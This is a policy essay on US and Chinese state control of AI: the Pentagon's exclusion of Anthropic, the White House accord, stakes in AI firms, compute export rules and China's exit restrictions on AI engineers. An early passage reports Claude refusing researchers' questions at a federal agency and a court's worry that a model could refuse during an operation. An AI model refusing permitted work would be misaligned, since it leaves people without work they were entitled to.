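The judges in Washington gave the government much more room. They asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law in his favour because national security was involved, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They cited one agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a claim by Anthropic that a potential military operation would breach its terms. They considered a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation a risk, whatever its maker's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malice.

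That evidence looks weaker in the California record. The refusals took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the Washington court also counted the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Every lab trains its own models, and nearly every model refuses some requests, so a future administration could use the same reasoning against almost any AI company it disliked.

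On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary. Seventeen former senior national security officials who had served under both parties supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued in their filing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards. They also warned that labs would have less reason to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring a designation. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending that day.

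The September ruling leaves Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain for now, and contractors that use Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts. But the Pentagon still does not have the unrestricted Claude it asked for in February. Rozenshtein wrote that by late February other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well. A company with many commercial customers can afford to refuse the government, as long as officials do not scare those customers away.

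### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeal ruling, Anthropic signed an agreement with the Trump administration, which was still calling the company a security risk. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and President Trump also signed the agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls at each company, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he called a "Super Intelligence Force".

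The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor the day after a bad report would break a promise but no law. Officials could still penalise the company by denying it federal contracts and export licences. The accord's force therefore depends on how willing an administration is to use its other powers, and the Anthropic case shows that it might use them for reasons that have little to do with safety.

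### Shares in AI companies

The administration has also sought influence and profit through shareholdings. On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that a public stake in the leading AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), he said it would almost be a partnership with the American public and would make people rich. Senator Sanders also wants the public to share in AI wealth, but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes Trump's interest to a dealmaker's desire for profit. Trump had just joked that he should have been a stockbroker, citing the government's stake in Intel.

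The US government got its Intel stake in August 2025 by turning subsidies into an $8.9 billion investment. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants it had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*. Days before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. He then suggested the stake, and Tan agreed. The stake's value rose as high as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

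The Financial Times reported in July 2026 on talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Sam Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. Under the plan, each leading American developer would put 5% of its equity into a public fund, which would pass the gains on to citizens.

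Altman argues that this is the best way to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want the government's goodwill. It was planning a stock-market listing, and Altman had been urging Congress to pay for AI testing instead of requiring official approval for new models. A government with shares in OpenAI might be more receptive to that request.

No such deal had been made by late November, when Mint still described the 5% stake only as a reported proposal. On 23 November Trump said he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but did not want to be sued, and joked that the Justice Department might accuse the government of insider trading. The administration kept buying into other companies. It has announced 43 deals for shares or rights to acquire them, for about $30 billion in total, but none gives it part of a frontier lab.

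### What a 5% stake would buy

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, so a 5% stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The fund would have to grow enormously to make anyone rich, and OpenAI's share price could fall.

The stake would give the government even less control than that sum suggests. If the shares carried ordinary votes, the government would have 5% of the vote, which could tip a close decision but could not, on its own, appoint a director, block a merger or remove Altman. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors anyway. Ordinary shareholders do not vote on which models to train, when to release them, who may use them or where to rent compute. The board and managers decide these things, so a 5% holding in Anthropic would not have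 got Hegseth the contract he wanted.

The terms attached to a stake matter more than its size. At Intel, the government accepted a passive role, with no board seat, and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. But it also received the right to buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would give the government more control. At OpenAI, it could let officials block the release of a model or the sale of a data centre, even if the share were worth only a tiny part of the company's value.

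### The regulator as part-owner

Owning shares in AI companies gives a government a conflict of interest. If it owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial reason to let the company release a model it would otherwise have held back. It could also favour OpenAI over a competitor when awarding contracts. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, speaking to CBS News, compared this to a referee having a stake in the teams. The conflict would be greater at Nvidia, because the same government decides which chips the company may sell to China. Trump's own finances add to the problem. His latest disclosure shows purchases of up to $265,000 in Nvidia shares in September, although the White House says independent managers make those decisions.

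Part of the objection is overstated. If officials blocked a release and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the federal government spends in a year. The government also already has a bigger interest in company profits, since it taxes them at 21%. But the tax applies to OpenAI's competitors too, so, unlike a stake, it gives officials no reason to favour one company. A president might also treat the share price as a daily public measure of his success. Trump already boasts about Intel's, which suggests that pride could sway him even where the money would not.

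The proposed fund answers the charge of favouritism fairly well, because if it held the same percentage of each leading developer, the government would have less reason to help one of them against the others. The government would still gain whenever regulators went easy on the whole group, and start-ups outside the fund would compete against companies that the state partly owned. Independent managers and non-voting shares would reduce these risks further, but the government would then have no say, as a shareholder, in how the labs behave.

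## The case for control over where compute is built and who uses it

An export licence gives a government some control over chips it does not own, even on another continent. In November 2026 the United States extended its licences to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Days later, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres in other countries. Supporters of such measures think the country that designs most of the world's AI chips should decide who uses them.

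### Renting chips that China cannot freely buy

American export rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. But a Chinese lab can still train a model on these chips by renting capacity in a Malaysian data centre and downloading the finished weights. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new controls, notes that companies have used data centres in Southeast Asia this way. By the Institute for Progress's count, foreign clouds supply more than a fifth of China's compute.

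Washington used to treat renting out computing capacity as outside its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised that a company doing this "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That advice follows from the idea that export law governs things that cross a border. Commerce later said it would enforce licence requirements on chips for Chinese companies' operations outside China, but according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

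The gap between the rules for selling chips and the rules for renting them is hard to defend if one accepts the reasons for the sales restrictions. A Chinese lab with 50,000 H100s can train the same model whether the chips are in Shenzhen or across the strait from Singapore. Renting does have one advantage for Washington, because a data centre can cut off a tenant but nobody can recall a chip that has been delivered to China.

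### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released its rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

The main provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so Alibaba's office in Singapore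 counts as Chinese.

Under the rule, a supplier must get records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

The rule also covers machines that are already installed. Suppose a Thai company bought 5,000 advanced chips last year to serve local banks. If it now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab, it needs permission from Washington, even though no chip has moved and no American is involved. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres already providing this much compute to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. American companies that run data centres abroad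 are not exempt.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts compute used by a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the controls simply by using a foreign customer as an intermediary. Read literally, this could cover a European start-up that rents 1,000 chips and sells a chatbot to a firm in Shanghai.

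One notable exemption covers "commercial recommender systems". A Chinese online shop can keep renting foreign chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, as long as the chips are used for nothing else and someone reports the arrangement to BIS. If the shop also used the chips to write product descriptions, it would lose the exemption, which excludes systems that generate new content.

Another part of the rule targets smuggling and applies based on where the chips are going instead of who will use them. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to reach forbidden buyers. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight, writing after the rule took effect, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with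 an exemption for deals between preapproved companies. Other firms' summaries, written before the rule was published, omit the Emirates. About 40 countries were already on the licence list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and Commerce can add more.

BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make or package chips, so that a restricted company cannot easily have its own designs manufactured through a third country. One side effect is that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rules and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

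### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The rule measures compute in total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one takes its peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

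The Vanguard USA cites a similar figure of about 750 from TechCrunch. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which again works out to about 15,800 TPP each. Reaching the limit takes fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 would be enough.

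For a frontier lab, 760 H100s is very little compute. OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much at the end of 2025. A lab that stayed just below the limit at one data centre would need over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the pause in Senator Sanders's bill would begin. The limit leaves a Chinese company enough compute for ordinary business software, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

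A determined lab could still rent a little compute in many places. BIS adds up the compute at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work as if they were one, but it has no obvious reason to add up unconnected sites. Fifty separate data centres with 700 H100s each would give a Chinese lab 35,000 chips. The lab could not pool them for one large training run without linking the sites, but it could use them to answer customers' questions or run many small experiments. This would be slow and expensive to manage, but a lab with few other sources of chips might put up with that.

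The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The Biden rule put countries into tiers and limited how much compute many of them could import. It also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, and the repeal ends that control. The new rule focuses less on the country where a chip ends up and more on the customer who uses it, which seems better suited to a technology that people can operate from anywhere. It is also stricter on small orders, because the Biden rule let companies export orders of up to 26.9 million TPP without a licence.

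### Enforcement and its limits

BIS cannot send inspectors into every data centre in Johor or São Paulo, so it depends on chip suppliers to question their customers, and on those customers wanting more chips later. Their need for more chips gives the United States a good deal of power, because an operator that loses access to new ones soon has an outdated data centre. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may also blacklist companies or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

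The agency's legal authority is less secure. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology through the cloud. The Senate had not passed it by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026), and it will lapse with this Congress in early January. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, but then issued the rule without the bill. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because BIS unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

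Another gap may be harder to explain to voters. The licence applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The unpassed bill would be a more natural way to close that gap.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to license sales of H200 chips directly to China. Under those licences, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of the shipments of that chip to American users (Federal Register, 2026). Alibaba already has American approval to buy tens of thousands of advanced chips, but a Thai data centre now needs approval before it can rent the company 800 H200s. Officials decide both case by case, so they could make the decisions consistent, but in principle they should worry more about chips sold to China, because they can never switch those off.

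### The threat to tax data centres abroad

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said American companies would not be allowed to build data centres in other countries, but immediately added that they could if they paid "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said his administration would stop a planned data centre in Finland. He called the plan a "breaking story" and added, "I haven't even said that to my people."

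Little had followed by late November. Trump gave no tax rate, start date or list of projects, and only Congress can impose federal taxes, as Bragg's *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026) points out. The White House's summary of the event did not explain how a restriction would work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). On 24 November the government of Alberta said there were still "no real details". The office of Nova Scotia's premier pointed to the 100% tariff on foreign films that Trump called for in 2025, which never took effect, according to CityNews' *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through* (2026).

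Trump's stated reason was that China "will take all of them", but he offered no evidence for this. He came close to a better argument when he said that the United States had let chipmaking go abroad and had suffered for it. A data centre is subject to the laws of the country it stands in. That country's government could seize it in a crisis, cut its power or order it to serve other customers first, and the United States could do little about it. The United States gave up most chip manufacturing to Taiwan, and Washington might reasonably want to avoid the same mistake with the machines that use the chips.

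But most of those machines are already in the United States, and the companies that build elsewhere usually have ordinary reasons. Customers get faster answers from a nearby data centre, a second site keeps a service running if the first fails, and some countries require companies to process certain data locally. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Ontario, told CityNews that the option of building abroad also helps American companies bargain with utilities and communities at home.

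They may need the help. In 2026 American voters supported limits on data centres in all but one of more than 50 local ballot measures. Trump wants residents to demand money from the developers instead: "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off" (Associated Press, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). Congress might also make building at home more expensive. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027, has published a draft that would tax receipts from data-centre services and remove several of the industry's tax breaks. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes the loss of tax breaks as the part more likely to pass. If both ideas became law, American companies would pay extra for data centres at home and abroad.

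It is also unclear what the tax would apply to. A tax on building abroad would clearly cover the one-gigawatt data centre Meta is building north of Edmonton. It would miss the planned site in Nova Scotia on which Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease, because EverWind Fuels will finance, build and own that site. Other companies could avoid the tax by leasing too. A tax on using foreign compute would be much harder to avoid, but it would apply to almost every American cloud company with customers overseas.

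The threat also conflicts with the rule that BIS had issued four days earlier. That rule lets American cloud companies import chips into Singapore or Brazil without the licence that their local competitors need. It thus encourages American companies to own the data centres in countries the US government does not fully trust, where they can monitor the customers. Trump's tax would discourage them from operating there.

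### Allied compute as an alternative

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worry in their Carnegie paper that authoritarian states will pull ahead as hosts of data centres. That gives the United States a reason to care which countries host them, but not to keep them all at home. Finland and Canada, for example, are democracies and NATO members. Europe has little AI computing power of its own, so if American companies stayed away, Europeans would have to go without, pay more to use machines in America, or find another supplier.

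Some governments are eager to be that supplier. Abu Dhabi is planning a five-gigawatt AI campus, including a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund owns Humain, an AI company that wants more than six gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) suggests that the tax could speed up such home-grown projects. They would still need American chips, though, and the article warns that tighter export controls could delay them.

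A middle course is to let allies host the compute on American conditions. Nine US partners, including the Emirates, pledged in November to protect sensitive AI technology. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the BIS rule controls whom data centres in allied countries serve, but does not ban American chips from them. This approach keeps allies as customers and gives Washington most of the security benefit that Trump says he wants. Its weakness is that the pledges work only if host governments are willing to turn away well-paying Chinese tenants.

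### How China directs its compute

China plans its computing capacity as it plans railways and power lines. Under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which Beijing approved in 2022, officials chose eight regions as national computing hubs. The programme aims to move work from the crowded eastern cities to western provinces with more land and cheaper electricity. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile own many of the machines, local governments have backed others, and private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent run their own. Central planners influence where companies build, but the owners mostly choose which models to run.

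The planning has not always worked well. Local governments rushed to build data centres after 2022, many of which did not have enough customers. By 2025 Beijing was restricting new projects and working on a national network to sell the unused capacity. Chips of different makes in distant provinces are difficult to pool, so a country can have a large total and still lack the big, uniform clusters that frontier training needs.

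Beijing has intervened more forcefully in the choice of chips. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. In November of that year Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with state funding would have to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete would have to remove foreign ones. This pressure could help explain why none of the American chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026. Chinese officials refuse American chips to build up their own chipmakers, but the effect on a Chinese lab that wants more compute this year is much the same as that of American controls meant to hold back China's AI.

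At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together held only about a fifth as much compute as Google. The Chinese government can decide where that compute goes and who makes it, but state direction has not yet produced much of it.

### Publicly funded compute elsewhere

Several democracies fund AI compute. They usually aim to give researchers and small companies access to machines they could not afford, and to depend less on American cloud providers. The table compares some of these programmes with a state-owned company in Saudi Arabia and El Capitan in the United States.

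| Programme | Who owns the chips | Who decides their use | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and European states | EuroHPC and German research bodies, through applications | 24,000 H100-class chips |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | The government approves users and subsidises their rent | 38,000 chips of various types |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | The University of Bristol, with government money | Public bodies, through applications | 5,400 H100-class chips |
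| Humain's new project with Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | A state-owned company | The company | 84 megawatts planned, perhaps 77,000 H100-equivalents |
| El Capitan, United States | The Department of Energy | The nuclear weapons laboratories | 44,500 H100-class chips |

The Saudi chip count is a rough estimate that assumes Humain gets as much compute from each megawatt as OpenAI did at the end of 2025. The other four programmes have about 112,000 chips in total. Even if every chip were as powerful as an H100, which the Indian ones are not, they would provide less than a tenth of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

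In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Public-private partnerships would build them with help from a €20 billion fund. If all five used chips like the H100, they would have about half a million in total, roughly half of what Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Britain wants to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, from a very low base.

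India's approach is the cheapest way to start. Private companies buy the chips and the government pays part of the rent for users it approves, so it bears less of the risk that the hardware will soon be out of date. But it also has less control. If a cloud company finds a customer who will pay more, the government has to raise its subsidy or hold the company to its contract.

Public ownership does not free these governments from American rules either. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips. If EuroHPC wanted to let a Chinese company use 1,000 of them, it would need a licence from the Commerce Department, even though Europeans paid for the machine and it is in Germany.

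### Data centres on American military land

The American military relies heavily on private companies for its computing. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The companies own the machines, and the military decides what to run on the capacity it rents.

The federal government has also begun to offer its land. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal departments, including the Pentagon, to find sites for private data centres. That October the Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California and Davis-Monthan in Arizona. Developers would pay for, own and run the data centres, and the Air Force would collect rent. OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas, is planned to have about 1.2 gigawatts on roughly 1,000 acres. At that density, the five bases could in theory hold more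 than three gigawatts if they could get the electricity, which would exceed OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

An Air Force base offers fences, guards and a landlord that is less exposed to local ballot measures. These are advantages for a government that fears spies and saboteurs. But leasing out land does not entitle the Air Force to any chips or to a say in which models the tenants train. To get either, it has to write that into the lease or use some other power, and a company that dislikes the terms can build on private land instead.

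## The case for keeping AI researchers in the country: China's travel rules

China has far less AI compute than the United States, so its strength in AI depends heavily on what its engineers know. Since early 2025, Beijing has reportedly made it harder for the most valuable engineers to travel abroad. Officials first advised leading AI executives to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some staff at private companies needed permission for overseas trips, and by late September some of their spouses and children needed it too. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources. China has also published a regulation on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September 2026 and works quite differently from the reported approvals.

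### Why Beijing wants its experts at home

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the approvals. The closest thing to an official explanation is a question-and-answer text about the published regulation, apparently from the ministries responsible, carried by the Chinese financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). One reason it gives for stricter exit rules is that some people illegally transfer technology overseas after leaving the country, which endangers China's industrial and technological security. The same answer also cites cross-border gambling and telephone fraud.

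State media presented the regulation mainly as help for travellers. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), an official summary, describes the new safety warnings for tourists but covers exit bans only in a phrase about refining "restrictive measures". In China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, says the regulation protects people before, during and after their journeys. Much of the regulation does deal with ordinary travel, and China recorded more than 697 million trips across its borders in 2025. But Asia Times (2026) described the regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how, and one of its clauses is aimed at preventing such leaks.

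The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* reports more specific reasons for the 2025 advice, namely data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. The worry about leaks makes sense even though DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of many of their models, because the weights don't include the team's tacit knowledge, such as how to get good results from second-rate chips. An engineer could share some of that knowledge over dinner at a conference without carrying any files for customs to inspect.

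A conference is also a good place to recruit. American labs can offer a Chinese researcher far more compute, and usually more money. If she needs permission to travel, officials can find out who invited her and who is paying. A recruiter can still call her at home, so the permission requirement matters mainly because it makes it harder for her to leave and take the job.

Beijing also had reason to fear arrests. In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she did not return to China until September 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal's report on the 2025 advice, officials worried that the United States might detain an AI executive in the same way and use the person as a bargaining chip. Avoiding the United States alone would not remove the risk, since Meng was arrested in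 Canada. The risk is a good argument for a warning but a weaker one for compulsory approval, because people who might be arrested already have a strong reason to stay at home.

Supporters of travel approval can also point out that other countries restrict people who know important secrets, as the United States does with security clearance holders. But those Americans accepted the restrictions when they took the job. A researcher at DeepSeek joined a private company and may learn only later that the state considers her too valuable to travel freely.

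### From advice to approval

The 2025 advice was not a ban. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign travel plans, but they did not necessarily need permission to go.

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Chinese government agencies had begun to require approval for overseas travel by some people doing advanced AI work, including at Alibaba and DeepSeek. The article, which cited people familiar with the matter, ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities had told startup founders, researchers and executives, among others, about the requirement. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

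China already restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives at state companies. State companies are also known to hold the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) explains that certain public servants and employees of state companies must submit a statement of their employer's opinion when they apply for a passport. People commonly understand this to mean that the employer must agree to the trip.

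The new approvals extend this approach to private companies but select people differently. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials add individuals to the list after assessing their importance to the country, not only their rank or employer. A young engineer who knows how to keep a huge training run stable could be on the list while her company's head of marketing is not. This suits the aim of protecting knowledge better than a rule for everyone above a certain grade, but it also makes the system hard to predict, because an engineer can't tell from her job title whether she needs permission.

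In late September, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by The Business Times that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's approval to travel, even for short trips. Departments had already told several people to get approval for family travel, and officials planned to add others over time. It was unclear whether the relatives of everyone on the list needed approval.

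Extending the restrictions to executives' families is easier to explain if officials want to give executives a reason to come back, or to stop families from settling abroad one member at a time. Bloomberg described the aim as keeping know-how from reaching the United States, but executives' young children presumably have none to leak. The extension also follows older practice, since the restrictions on nuclear scientists and state executives affect their families too.

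Bloomberg's two reports leave out which agencies keep the list, how many people are on it, how long a decision takes and how often officials refuse. The evidence comes largely from Bloomberg. The Decoder's article, for example, relays Bloomberg's report and adds no confirmation of the approvals. The two Bloomberg reports are credible because they are consistent with each other and with China's treatment of other experts, but outsiders cannot check how strictly officials apply the rule.

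### The regulation of 15 September 2026

The published rules are in Order No. 841, a 19-article regulation from the State Council, China's central government. The council approved it on 29 June, and Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The text came out on 31 July. Bloomberg had reported the travel approvals more than two months earlier, so the regulation cannot have been their original legal basis.

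Article 4 sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

- Immigration authorities may ban someone for six months to three years after the person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally.
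- A State Council department or a provincial government may ban someone for the same length of time if the person broke the law abroad in a way that endangered national security and interests. The period starts on the day the person returns to China.
- The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments may ban someone who has violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters, if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed limit.

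The third ground matters most to AI companies. It requires both a violation of the rules and a possible danger to the country's technological security, although Asia Times' summary suggests that either is enough. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, also read it as requiring both. They conclude that officials may not use it against someone merely because of her occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval.

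| | Reported travel approval | Exit ban for technology violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Unnamed sources | Published regulation |
| People covered | Selected founders, researchers and executives, and some relatives | Chinese citizens who have broken the relevant rules |
| Test | The person's importance to the country | A violation that may endanger industrial or technological security |
| Who decides | Unnamed government agencies | The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments |
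| Effect | The person must ask before each trip | The person may not leave |
| Duration | Unknown | No fixed limit |

The requirement of a violation offers less protection than it might seem to, because technology can leave China in many ways. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even a conversation could count as a cross-border transfer. They suggest special care with research staff in fields such as AI, chips and biomedicine. They also want key technical staff to check before a trip whether the controls cover what they know, and to keep a record of the check. On this reading, an engineer might break the rules just by explaining a controlled technique to a colleague in Singapore.

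Article 3 could also apply to people looking for a job abroad. Travellers must give true and lawful reasons in their applications, and officials can ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons. If an engineer applied for a passport to go on holiday and officials found an invitation to a job interview in California, they could refuse her the passport or stop her from leaving.

### The older law behind the new rules

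An older law already lets officials keep people in the country, so the regulation adds less power than some headlines suggested. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) covers people serving criminal sentences, criminal suspects and people whom a court has barred from leaving because of an unsettled civil case. It also covers anyone who the competent State Council departments judge "may endanger national security or interests", even if that person has broken no rule.

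Song found no authoritative definition of "national security or interests" in this clause, of what endangers them, or of which departments have the authority to decide. Officials had used the clause against dissidents, human rights lawyers and their families, and independent economists and academics. The spouse of an AI researcher is therefore safer under the new regulation, which requires a violation, than under the 2012 law, which could be applied to someone who has done nothing wrong. China's Passport Law also lets officials refuse a passport if a State Council department believes the applicant would undermine national security or cause major losses to the country's interests after leaving.

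The main change for technology is that the regulation names the Ministry of Commerce and ties exit bans to the export rules. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who thinks the restrictions "send a message" that China will act against leaks. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warns that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. He says outsiders won't know how China uses the power until officials have applied it to real cases.

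Some Chinese scholars raise a more basic objection. Under China's Legislation Law, only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee may authorise penalties that restrict personal liberty. Song reports the argument that an exit ban is such a restriction, so the State Council could not create new grounds for one by regulation. The government can answer that Article 12 ends by allowing exit bans in "other circumstances" under laws or administrative regulations, which makes the objection unlikely to succeed even if it is sound.

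Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, not to foreign researchers working in China. The 2012 law has separate grounds for keeping foreigners in the country, including suspicion of a crime. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on security controls, thinks officials might use these grounds against a foreigner who broke China's export-control rules.

### Notice and appeal

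Before the new regulation, people often discovered an exit ban at the airport. Thousands of travellers at Shanghai's Pudong airport learned of their bans shortly before boarding. A 1987 government notice required officials to tell people about a ban as early as possible, but Song found that the authorities usually just entered the person's name in the border-control database. Some people could not find out which authority had banned them, so they did not know whom to challenge.

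Article 6 of the new regulation should help some of them. The authority that imposes a ban must now tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. A Chinese citizen can in theory request an administrative review of a government agency's decision or sue the agency. A researcher who received a proper notice would at least know which allegation to answer.

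But officials need not notify someone if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. This exception is large, because a ban for endangering technological security would often be easy to describe as a national security matter. People banned on that ground may therefore be the least likely to be notified.

The reported approvals are even harder to challenge. Song and Guan distinguish a formal exit ban from an employer's approval procedure or its custody of passports. Someone who travels without her employer's approval may face discipline at work, but border officers can stop her only if a competent authority has formally imposed a ban and notified them. If the AI approvals work like an employer's procedure, a listed researcher might legally be able to board a plane without permission, provided she has a valid passport and her company isn't holding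 it. She would be taking a serious risk, because officials could turn an informal refusal into a formal ban under the national security clause.

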